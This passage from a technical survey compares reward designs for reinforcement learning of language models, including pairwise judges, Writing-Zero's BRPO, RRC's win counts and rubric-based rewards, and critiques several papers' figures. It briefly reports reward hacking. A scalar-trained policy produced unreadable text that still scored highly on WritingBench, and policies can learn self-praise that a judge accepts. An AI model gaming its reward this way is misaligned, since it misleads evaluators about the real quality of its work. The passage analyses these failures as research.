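*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the standard in steps. For each writing task, it collects a response from the initial policy and responses from four stronger models, and sorts them by quality. On each task, the policy competes against the weakest response first and moves to the next one up once it wins. The method raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen 7B model on three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49. That gain is for the entire method, which also selects tasks with plenty of room for improvement.

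A single win promotes a task to the harder reference, and the schedule never moves it back down. If the policy has a 30% chance of winning, the task will move to the harder reference after about three attempts on average, whether or not the policy has improved. Lei and colleagues make winning harder by always showing the policy's response second, because judges tend to favour the first response. This also avoids the need for a second judgment in the opposite order.

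*AudioRSI* offers a more direct comparison, though in audio question answering rather than dialogue. Fan and colleagues reward a correct answer and add a score from a judge that compares the model's reasoning with other reasoning on the same question. The model answered 76.10% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly when the other reasoning came from the current policy, 74.90% when it was fixed reasoning from another model, and 74.60% with no comparisons. This is only weak evidence for references that change with the policy, because the gap between the first two figures is 12 questions and each figure comes from one training run. Some of the gain may also come from averaging more verdicts, since each sample had seven opponents when the current policy supplied them.

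A reference can also change at every step. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that picks one of the policy's own current samples at random and compares the others with it. The average win rate then stays near 0.5 however good the policy becomes. This preserves the slope, but the reward can no longer be used to tell whether the policy is improving. The sample picked may also be a bad one, and therefore a bad reference. For this reason, *RRC* (2026) takes its references from a separate reference policy, so their quality does not depend on the policy in training.

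### Coarser verdicts

Many judges give a verdict of better, equal or worse instead of a confidence score. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the LLM team at Shopee, an e-commerce company, used such a judge to train the reasoning model CompassMax-V3-Thinking. A reply earns 1 if the judge considers it better than or equal to the reference and 0 if worse. *Writing-RL* and *AudioRSI* give 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

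The difference between these two mappings depends on how readily the judge declares a tie. The table uses the win probabilities above for Sam's replies, before any length penalty. A strict judge declares a tie only when the win probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, and a lenient one when it is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each cell gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Reply | Win rate | Compass, strict | Three levels, strict | Compass, lenient | Three levels, lenient |
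|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, warm) | 0.70 (+0.78) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.5 (0) |
| B (short, cold) | 0.30 (−0.78) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0.5 (0) |
| C (long, warmest) | 0.80 (+1.18) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.41) |
| D (long, cold, no name) | 0.20 (−1.18) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.41) |

With the strict judge, the two mappings agree, and neither distinguishes A from C or B from D. With the lenient judge, the Compass mapping rewards B, the cold reply, as much as A and C, so the policy learns only to avoid replies like D. The three-level mapping still separates C from A and B, but rewards A and B equally.

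Shopee chose a coarse reward because its team found that scores from Bradley-Terry reward models were unreliable near the group average, where a small error can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. They call this "advantage flipping". Their judge writes out its reasoning and can declare a tie, so it doesn't have to rank replies that are nearly the same. Shopee added 6,000 tied pairs to the training data, and on its in-house test the judge recognised 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for the earlier scalar model. Accuracy on ties matters because mistaking a tie for a loss changes the reward from 1 to 0. The claim that the design "fundamentally prevents" flipping goes too far, since a wrong verdict still reverses the advantage's sign.

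Coarse verdicts also make the fixed-reference problem worse. If each of eight replies has a 95% chance of being judged better than the reference, all eight win in 66% of groups, and every advantage in those groups is zero. A win rate would at least preserve small differences for normalisation to enlarge. Shopee found groups with identical rewards across its training tasks. It removed prompts that smaller models consistently solved, and found that sampling more replies per prompt cut the rate of such groups by 17%. After further changes to the rewards, about 5% of groups still had no differences.

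### Rubric verdicts for research reports

StepFun chose the coarser signal for one of Step 3.5 Flash's training tasks, writing research reports. A judge checks each report against a rubric and marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun then converts these verdicts into binary values.

An earlier StepFun paper, *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), explains why. The team first scored the three verdicts 1, 0.5 and 0, but found less agreement on "partially satisfied", both among strong models and between models and human experts. It then removed the middle value. Partial satisfaction counts as 0 for something the report should do and as 1 for a fault it should avoid, where the criterion's negative weight lowers the reward.

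Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for comparing costs and 2 for covering recent work, and takes off 2 for unsupported claims. A report compares costs only in part, covers recent work fully and makes a few unsupported claims. It would score 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5 with the original values and 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 with the binary ones.

StepFun says that the change made the signal clearer and sped up training, but gives no figures. The change also means that a report with half a cost comparison earns no more than a report with none, so a policy that never produces a complete comparison gets no reward for moving towards one.

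## Writing-Zero and RRC: rewards from comparisons among samples and anchors

A fixed reference like the one in Step 3.5 Flash gives a weaker signal once the policy outperforms it, but the group of samples that GRPO draws for each prompt improves along with the policy. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one of these samples at random and compares the rest with it. *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction) counts each reply's wins over all the other samples, or over a set of stored responses called anchors.

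### A judge that writes its own criteria

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built their judge for Chinese writing tasks, from essays to messages between friends. It receives a prompt, two responses and four general principles: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge adds criteria specific to the request, gives every criterion a weight, and writes a critique comparing the two responses. It then scores each response from 0 to 10.

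This is pairwise judgment in which the judge writes its own rubric. For Sam's message, it might add "keeps to two sentences" and "responds to his disappointment", then score A 8.5 and R 7. But the judge writes the criteria after seeing both responses, so it could pick ones that suit the response it already prefers.

The team started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example judgments for 1,000 pairs, each in both orders. Claude gave the response shown first the higher score about 60% of the time. The team kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the recorded preference in both orders.

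After fine-tuning on these examples, the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response at least 2 points higher, 0 for a tie and −1 for scoring it lower. For a smaller lead, the reward was proportionally lower, so a lead of 0.5 gave 0.25. The team discarded prompts on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, and stopped training early because these made up more than 95% of prompts by the later stages.

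### Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization

The policy then trains with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), a variant of GRPO:

1. The policy samples a group of G responses to a prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each response with the reference and scores both.
4. A response gets +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes more than once, the response must win every vote.
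5. The algorithm discards the prompt if the rewards are too lopsided, meaning that the absolute value of their sum, divided by G, exceeds 0.6. In a group of 16, it keeps the prompt only if between 4 and 12 responses win.
6. The reward serves directly as the advantage, with no group average to subtract and no standard deviation to divide by.

Suppose the judge ranks Sam's replies C, A, B, D. The advantages depend on which reply the algorithm draws.

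| Reference drawn | C | A | B | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Discarded |
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Kept |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Kept |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Kept |

A single draw of the reference only splits the group in two. Over the three usable draws, the average advantages are 1 for C, 0.33 for A, −0.33 for B and −1 for D, so the full order emerges if similar prompts recur often enough in training. But a single update may make A less likely only because A was the reference.

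Jia and colleagues say that the advantages need no normalisation because their expected value is zero. Here the average is zero over the usable draws but −0.25 over all four, because the reference cannot beat itself and gets −1. Requiring unanimous votes lowers the average further, because a response exactly as good as the reference would win both of two independent votes only a quarter of the time.

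The team considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but found that it soon became too weak as the policy improved. A random current sample avoids this problem and requires only 15 comparisons for a group of 16.

### What Writing-Zero gained

The team trained two policies, Writing-Zero directly from the base model and Writing-R1 from a model already fine-tuned for writing. It also trained both starting models with a scalar reward model and GRPO.

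| Starting model | Training reward | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | Scalar model | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | Pairwise judge | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar model | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The rewards rank differently on the two tests. When the base model trained on the scalar reward, its responses degenerated into largely unreadable text, yet it got the highest score in the table on WritingBench, a public benchmark. Jia and colleagues attribute that score to reward hacking. Their in-house test has 211 prompts, and a separate reward model trained on annotated responses to those prompts scores the output. They report that its scores agree closely with human judgment.

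Human raters also compared the fine-tuned policies on 166 prompts. They preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and rated the rest equal. Against the scalar-trained version, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the human ratings support the pairwise reward much less clearly than the in-house score does.

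The pairwise judge was also less accurate than the scalar model. On the in-house sets of preference pairs, it agreed with the recorded choice 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model, which was trained on far more data. The pairwise judge may still have been harder to exploit. Writing-Zero's responses were 31% shorter than those of the scalar-trained base model, and its explanations of how well it had met the request were 86% shorter.

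The experiment changed the judge and the algorithm together, so it cannot show which one helped. A run that used the scalar model's scores to decide BRPO's comparisons would separate their effects.

### Why the probability of a letter makes a poor reward

BRPO converts the judge's verdict to +1 or −1. A common alternative keeps more detail by using the probability the judge assigns to the winning letter. In the version *RRC* uses as its baseline, the current policy writes a reference response by choosing the most probable token at each step. The judge then compares a sampled reply with this reference, and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the sampled reply's letter.

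When the judge writes out its reasoning first, that probability tends to end up near 0 or 1, because once the judge has written "the first reply is warmer and keeps to the limit, so it is better", the letter it will choose is almost certain. C and A might then get 0.98 and 0.97, and B and D 0.02 and 0.03. GRPO would give C and A nearly the same advantage, and would rank D above B because of a 0.01 difference.

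*RRC* measured this collapse in a judge trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written feedback. Of the judge's probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9 and 11.7% lay between. Because this judge rated single responses, the figures only suggest a similar collapse in pairwise judgment.

The paper's second objection is that the probability mixes confidence with quality. If two replies are identical except that one misspells Sam's name, a judge can be almost certain which is better even though the difference is small. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert that certainty into a very large difference in score.

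Both objections concern raw token probabilities. StepFun trains its judge's confidence score with a loss that favours accurate win rates, and *RRC* does not compare its method with a judge trained this way. *RRC* does test a judge that answers with a letter without reasoning first, which should spread probability more evenly across the letters, but this made little difference to the trained policy.

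### Counting wins

The first replacement, self-competitive ranking, has the judge compare every pair of samples and choose a winner. The reward for reply i is

r_i = α × (number of other samples that reply i beats)

where α is a scaling factor, set to 0.1. With the order C, A, B, D, the replies have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and GRPO gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Contrary to *RRC*'s claim, these rewards don't reflect how far apart the replies are when the judge is consistent. Four replies in a strict order always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether A is far better than B or barely better. If all four are equally good and the judge must still choose, the top-ranked one gets 1.34 despite being no better than the rest. Distance affects the rewards only through the judge's errors. When two replies are close, the judge sometimes prefers one and sometimes the other, which brings their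 average win counts together. Making the judge more consistent removes that information.

The second replacement, anchor-guided ranking, can preserve some distance. A fixed reference policy writes n anchor responses to each prompt before training, and

r_i = α × (number of anchors that reply i beats)

Suppose Sam's prompt has four anchors, and reply C beats all four, A beats three, B beats one and D beats none. Their advantages, in that order, are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The gap between A and B is now twice the gap between C and A, because two anchors fall between A and B in quality and only one falls between C and A. Replies that beat the same number of anchors tie.

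The policy can improve beyond the anchors, as it can beyond any fixed reference. *RRC* still favors anchors over current samples because they keep the standard constant. If the anchors improved with the policy, the same reply would earn a lower reward later in training. Jia and colleagues had the opposite concern, that references would become outdated.

*RankBuffer* (2026) offers some evidence on this disagreement. It keeps an ordered list of earlier responses to each prompt and uses one judge call to place each new response in the list. When the list began with responses from an existing dataset, updating it during training raised the average benchmark score from 55.01 to 57.27. When it began with the policy's own early responses, updating it lowered the score from 56.54 to 55.34. RRC's anchors resemble the policy's early responses, so leaving them fixed may do little harm over a short run.

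If wins were the whole reward, the factor α would cancel out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. But for policies that reason before answering, *RRC* adds 1 for following the required format. At α = 0.1, the best of eight replies gets only 0.7 for its wins, less than it gets for the format. Results worsened when α rose above 1, which *RRC* attributes to amplified noise. A simpler explanation may be that the format bonus lost its influence.

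### Voting

To make the verdicts more reliable, *RRC* can have the judge compare each pair eight times and take the majority. It randomizes the order of the two responses, which reduces position bias. A 4–4 split against an anchor counts as a win for the policy's reply, whereas BRPO would count any split vote as a loss.

Voting corrects random errors but not a bias that all the votes share. Jia and colleagues found that eight votes raised their judge's accuracy on one set of pairs from 57.5% to 59.2%. If the votes had been independent, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 66% of the time, so the judge was evidently repeating many of the same mistakes.

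### Repairing cycles

Pairwise verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose the judge still prefers C to A and A to B, but now prefers B to C, perhaps because it gives Sam's limit more weight when comparing C's five sentences with B's two short ones. All three still beat D.

| Reply | Wins, consistent order | Advantage | Wins, with B over C | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (long, warmest) | 3 | +1.34 | 2 | +0.58 |
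| A (short, warm) | 2 | +0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
| B (short, cold) | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
| D (long, cold, no name) | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

One reversed verdict has made the cold reply B as desirable as A. Experiments covered later measure how often judges give contradictory verdicts like this.

*RRC* repairs cycles with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that overrides the fewest votes. Say the judge votes eight times on each pair, and C beats A 6–2, A beats B 7–1, B beats C 5–3 and D loses every vote. The order C, A, B, D overrides two votes for A over C, one for B over A and five for B over C, a total of 8. The order A, B, C, D overrides 10, and every other order overrides at least 12, so the rule restores C, A, B, D and the original advantages.

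Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since eight replies have 40,320 possible orders and 16 have about 21 trillion. The method instead accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts the unanimous verdicts against D, then A over B, then C over A. Those last two imply C over B, so it skips the narrow majority for B over C. This shortcut finds the best order here but is not guaranteed to do so in general. With only one vote per pair, three orders would each override a single verdict, and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

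Training without the repair lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. But the rule finds the order closest to the judge's votes, and those votes may be wrong. In the example, it discards the only one of the three verdicts in which the judge applied Sam's length limit.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) treats cycles as a real feature of preferences instead of noise. Cycles can arise when different qualities decide different pairs, as warmth and length do here, and a single score per reply cannot represent them. The paper's reward model compares replies along several learned dimensions. It calculates an advantage on each dimension and adds these up with weights that depend on the prompt.

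With three dimensions, the policy won 56.51% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry model. This doesn't show that cycles carry useful information, because the method still reduces each reply to one advantage. Much of the gain came from other parts of the design. Normalising all dimensions together lowered the score by about 4 points, and switching off a controller that stops one dimension from dominating lowered it by 3.67.

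### The number of judge calls

Comparing all pairs of m samples takes m(m − 1)/2 judge calls, while comparing each sample with n anchors takes m × n. *RRC* uses eight samples and eight anchors in its main experiments.

| Method | Calls for 8 samples | Calls for 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One reference per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 |
| All pairs, eight votes | 224 | 960 |
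| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 1,024 |

The paper mistakenly gives the number of calls needed to compare all pairs as O(m log m). Its formula grows with the square of m, and the text elsewhere describes the growth as quadratic. Going from 8 to 16 samples multiplies the calls by 4.3, while m log m would grow only 2.7 times. A sorting procedure could achieve O(m log m) by inferring some verdicts from others, but this method compares every pair.

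Anchors also don't save calls at the scale of the main experiments. They need fewer calls only when n is below (m − 1)/2, so eight anchors start to save calls at 18 samples. Yet the reported training time was shorter with anchor wins (10.6 hours) than with group wins (13.2 hours), and about the same as with token probabilities (10.5 hours). With eight votes, anchor wins took 11.8 hours and group wins took 15.2.

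*RRC* attributes the saving to writing the anchors in advance, but the judge still has to compare every new reply with each anchor. Some of the saving may come from scheduling, because the judge can start on each reply as soon as it is finished if the anchors already exist. The timings also depend on running eight copies of the judge in parallel, and the extra calls would slow down a team with less hardware more.

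Tournaments are another way to save calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs knockout tournaments among eight samples and adds up each sample's wins. One tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls, so three take 21, compared with 28 for all pairs.

After one pass through the training data, three tournaments scored 52.28 on a benchmark of research reports and all pairs scored 46.25. After the second pass, three tournaments fell to 47.81 and all pairs rose to 50.57. Four tournaments, which used the same 28 calls as all pairs, went from 46.33 to 55.04. Because the scores changed so much between passes, they are weak evidence of how many comparisons a policy needs. Other systems avoid the extra calls by training a judge on comparisons and then having it score each reply alone.

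### How much RRC improved the policy

The main experiments train a Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO. The judges are 3B or 8B Llama models trained on about 40,500 HelpSteer3 comparisons. The generative judges were also trained on the accompanying human feedback, while the scalar models were trained only on the preference labels. This extra information gives the generative judges an advantage over the scalar models, but the ways of turning the generative judges' verdicts into rewards can be compared fairly.

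In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the policy's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4's responses, and the benchmark adjusts the win rate for length. The policy in the table reasons before it answers, but the judge receives only the answer. The policy scored 27.4 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Token probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
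| Token probability, judge without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Group wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Anchor wins | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Group wins, eight votes and cycle repair | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Anchor wins, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 |

Counting group wins and counting anchor wins both beat using token probabilities with either judge. The differences between the two counts are too small to favour one on 805 prompts. Voting helped in this setting, but when the policy answered without reasoning, voting lowered the anchor score with the 8B judge from 35.2 to 34.8.

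To test how much of the improvement came from consulting the judge more often, *RRC* gave the token-probability method as many judge calls as the win-count method, using the 3B judge. Majority voting on the same pair raised the token-probability method's score from 31.4 to 32.8, while averaging the probabilities lowered it to 30.1. Repeated judgments alone therefore don't explain the gain.

But the control still compared each reply with one reference, whereas the win counts used seven or eight opponents. The paper doesn't report a run that averages the probabilities over the same eight anchors, which would show whether counting wins matters or only the number of opponents.

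The evaluation also relies on models. GPT-4o helped select the best checkpoint of each run, using the same procedure as AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-5 did the final evaluation. Neither was the judge used in training, so the policy is less likely to have scored well by exploiting that judge's particular flaws. But models may share preferences for certain styles, and *RRC* reports no human evaluation. Model-scored benchmarks can be badly wrong, as when WritingBench gave unreadable text a high score.

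*RankBuffer* provides a partial replication with a Qwen3 8B policy. Group wins scored highest among the existing ranking methods it tested, and the paper's own method nearly matched them with less than half the judge tokens. However, the same Qwen3 30B model served as judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so a policy that learned this judge's preferences would also have scored well on the benchmarks.

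Tests with answer keys avoid the problem. With the 8B judge, replacing token probabilities with anchor wins and eight votes raised the Llama policy's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 41.2% to 48.6%. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the score rose from 51.4% to 56.9%. The policy had scored 55.4% before training, so most of this gain made up for the drop caused by training on token probabilities. With a Qwen2.5 7B policy and the 3B judge, the same change raised the MATH-500 score from 48.8% to 52.6%.

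## Rubrics as Rewards: scoring each response alone

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each reply alone against a rubric. They used these scores as the reward for medical and science questions, where a good answer has several parts and a program can check few of them. Their results are the best evidence that a judge does better with written criteria than with a bare rating scale. But they compared rubric scores only with other scores, so the experiments don't show that scoring beats pairwise judgment.

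### From a reference answer to a reward

The Scale AI team had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. Each model received its questions with reference answers and turned each answer into self-contained criteria, 7.5 per question on average. During training, the judge receives these criteria but not the reference answer.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. The rubric has seven criteria in four categories, and the table shows one criterion from each category.

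| Category | Weight in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours |
| Important | 0.7 | Explains why only a partial correction comes first |
| Optional | 0.3 | Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection |

In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and answers yes or no. The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

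reward = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_K·c_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where c_k is 1 if the reply meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. The division keeps rewards between 0 and 1 for rubrics of any length, though it doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1 for training. The judge determines how much each failure matters.

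That freedom helps when one mistake ruins an answer. Suppose a reply does the calculation correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq. It could miss the criteria on dose, partial correction and overcorrection and still earn 2.7 of the 5.3 points, a reward of 0.51. A judge giving an overall rating could mark the same reply 2 out of 10. But nobody could tell from that rating which criteria the reply had failed, and with only ten possible ratings for the 16 replies in a group, some replies must tie. Experiments covered later measure how often this happens.

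Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit. But the pitfall in their medical example is worded the opposite way, so with a positive weight it would reward a reply for leaving out the warning. Pitfalls may have had little influence anyway, since removing them left the test score unchanged at 37.2%.

### Sam's replies

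Under explicit aggregation, Sam's four replies score as follows, with the criterion weights in brackets.

| Reply | Length (2) | Name (1) | Reward | With a third criterion for warmth (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, warm) | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| B (short, cold) | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C (long, warmest) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| D (long, cold, no name) | 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |

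The original rubric ranks C below A, but even a perfectly accurate judge using it would give A and B the same score. The last column adds the criterion "acknowledges Sam's disappointment", which puts A above B and changes their GRPO advantages from 0.96 each to 1.18 for A and 0.51 for B.

Rubrics can cover more than dry requirements. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate medical rubrics lists empathy among the possible subjects. But someone has to think of the criterion before training, and a response can still satisfy it with a stock phrase.

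### Rubrics against plain ratings

In the main experiments, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 replies per prompt, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. One baseline asked the judge for a Likert rating from 1 to 10, and another also gave it the reference answer. In relative terms, rubrics with implicit aggregation beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Their advantage over ratings with a reference answer was small.

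Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment that separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
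| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1. Rubrics as Rewards claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpasses ratings with a reference, but a 0.3-point lead doesn't support that. What appears to be the same training set-up scores 35.9% in one of the paper's tables and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point mean little.

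Breaking the judgment into parts seems to help even when the rubric doesn't pass on a stronger model's knowledge. Training with rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, still gave a score of 31.9%, although that run used slightly more training prompts. The test may favour the method, because HealthBench also grades replies by rubric.

Rubrics also helped judges recognise good answers. For about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, o3 wrote a worse version of each. With the rubric, judges of every size more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and small judges improved most. In training, the policy scored 26.7% when a 7-billion-parameter judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave plain ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

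Two results weaken the case for adding up separate checks. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so weighting criteria by category brought no visible benefit. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

Rubrics as Rewards uses medical conversations from HealthBench, which are closer to dialogue than its exam-style science questions. But their scoring mainly rewards correct and complete advice, and the paper lists dialogue as an area that still needs testing.

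### What criterion labels reveal

Separate checks have another advantage, which Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state formally. If a judge has labelled every criterion for two replies, the weighted totals determine which reply the rubric prefers:

a beats b exactly when reward(a) > reward(b)

We can't recover the rubric labels from a preference alone. With weights of 2 and 1, a reply to Sam can score 0, 1, 2 or 3 points before normalisation, and each total corresponds to a different pattern of passes and failures. If we know only that C beats D, six combinations of patterns remain possible. The labels narrow these to one, in which C used the name but broke the length limit and D failed both criteria.

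The argument is correct, but only for preferences *under the rubric*. A pairwise judge might prefer A to B because A is warmer, and that preference can't be computed from the two original labels. Explicit aggregation also sums the labels before the policy update, so GRPO receives a single number per reply, as it would from a comparison. The labels are mainly useful to developers, who can see which requirement the policy keeps failing and check whether the judge was right.

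All this depends on the judge labelling criteria accurately. Xie and colleagues tested three labelling methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. In the first, the model wrote a yes-or-no verdict. In the second, it supplied the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the third, a small linear classifier called a probe predicted the label from the model's internal state. Only the probe needs training, but it writes no judgment, so it is not a generative reward model.

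The table gives results for models without fine-tuning. The general test uses weighted accuracy. The science test, built from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, uses macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising met and unmet criteria. A score of 1 on either test means perfect agreement.

| Judge size | General: written | General: Yes/No probability | General: probe | Science: written | Science: Yes/No probability | Science: probe |
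|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Small judges that write their verdicts are too lenient. On the science test, the 1.7B model wrongly marked a criterion as met in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly marked one as unmet in 4.2%. It tends to give credit when a reply mentions the right topic. For example, it credited one reply with explaining that fusion converts mass into energy, when the reply said only that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium.

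In a human check of 600 general-test labels, agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9% by weight. Most disagreements were over softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Warmth would presumably be another softer criterion.

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. The policy's rubric score, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7B probe and to 0.594 with the 8B judge that wrote verdicts. The confidence intervals overlap, so the small probe may not be better, but it used less than a tenth of the judging time. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6.

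The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on the fixed science test, but training with it produced the worst policy, which scored 0.506. In a sample of eight groups late in training, the probe gave nearly the same reward to every reply in a group, so GRPO had little training signal.

Checking criteria one at a time can also require many model calls. Xie and colleagues' written-verdict judge makes a separate call for every criterion, so four replies with 7.5 criteria each need 30 calls. Comparing all pairs would need six, and comparing each reply with one reference would need four.

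### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Sam's rubric rewards B as much as A because it omits warmth. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate how much damage such omissions can do. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. If g is the average direction of the policy update, then

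‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The second shrinks as developers add the missing criteria. The formula gives only an upper limit. If all the sampled replies were equally warm, for example, leaving out warmth would do no harm. The formula also assumes that every added criterion belongs to the true reward, and a badly chosen one would introduce a new error.

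Their remedy is to look for missing criteria during training. For each prompt, the method samples eight replies from the current policy and eight from an earlier version, and pairs them up. A language model, o3-mini, looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Given A and B, o3-mini might notice that only A responds to Sam's disappointment and propose the warmth criterion. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric. A judge then scores each reply alone against the expanded rubric, and this score supplies the reward.

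This can also catch tricks that the policy learns during training, such as self-praise, where a reply calls its own advice the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim. A rubric written in advance is unlikely to include a rule against this.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and on held-out prompts of the same kind, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

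| Training reward | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Plain rating | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from single replies | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from pairs, initial policy | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from pairs, previous policy | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

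Criteria drawn from pairs of replies worked better than criteria drawn from single replies, which supports the idea that it is easier to notice how two replies differ than what one reply leaves out. Rubrics again beat plain ratings, but the two methods used different judges, with o3-mini giving the ratings and GPT-4.1-mini checking replies against the rubrics.

The human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but after adjustment for length (last column), the trained policy did no better than its starting model. Long replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist, as Gosai and colleagues found in spoken conversations. Criteria drawn from pairs still gained 2 to 3 points after the adjustment. Every training prompt was a single turn, so the experiment covers everyday requests but not memory or consistency across a conversation.

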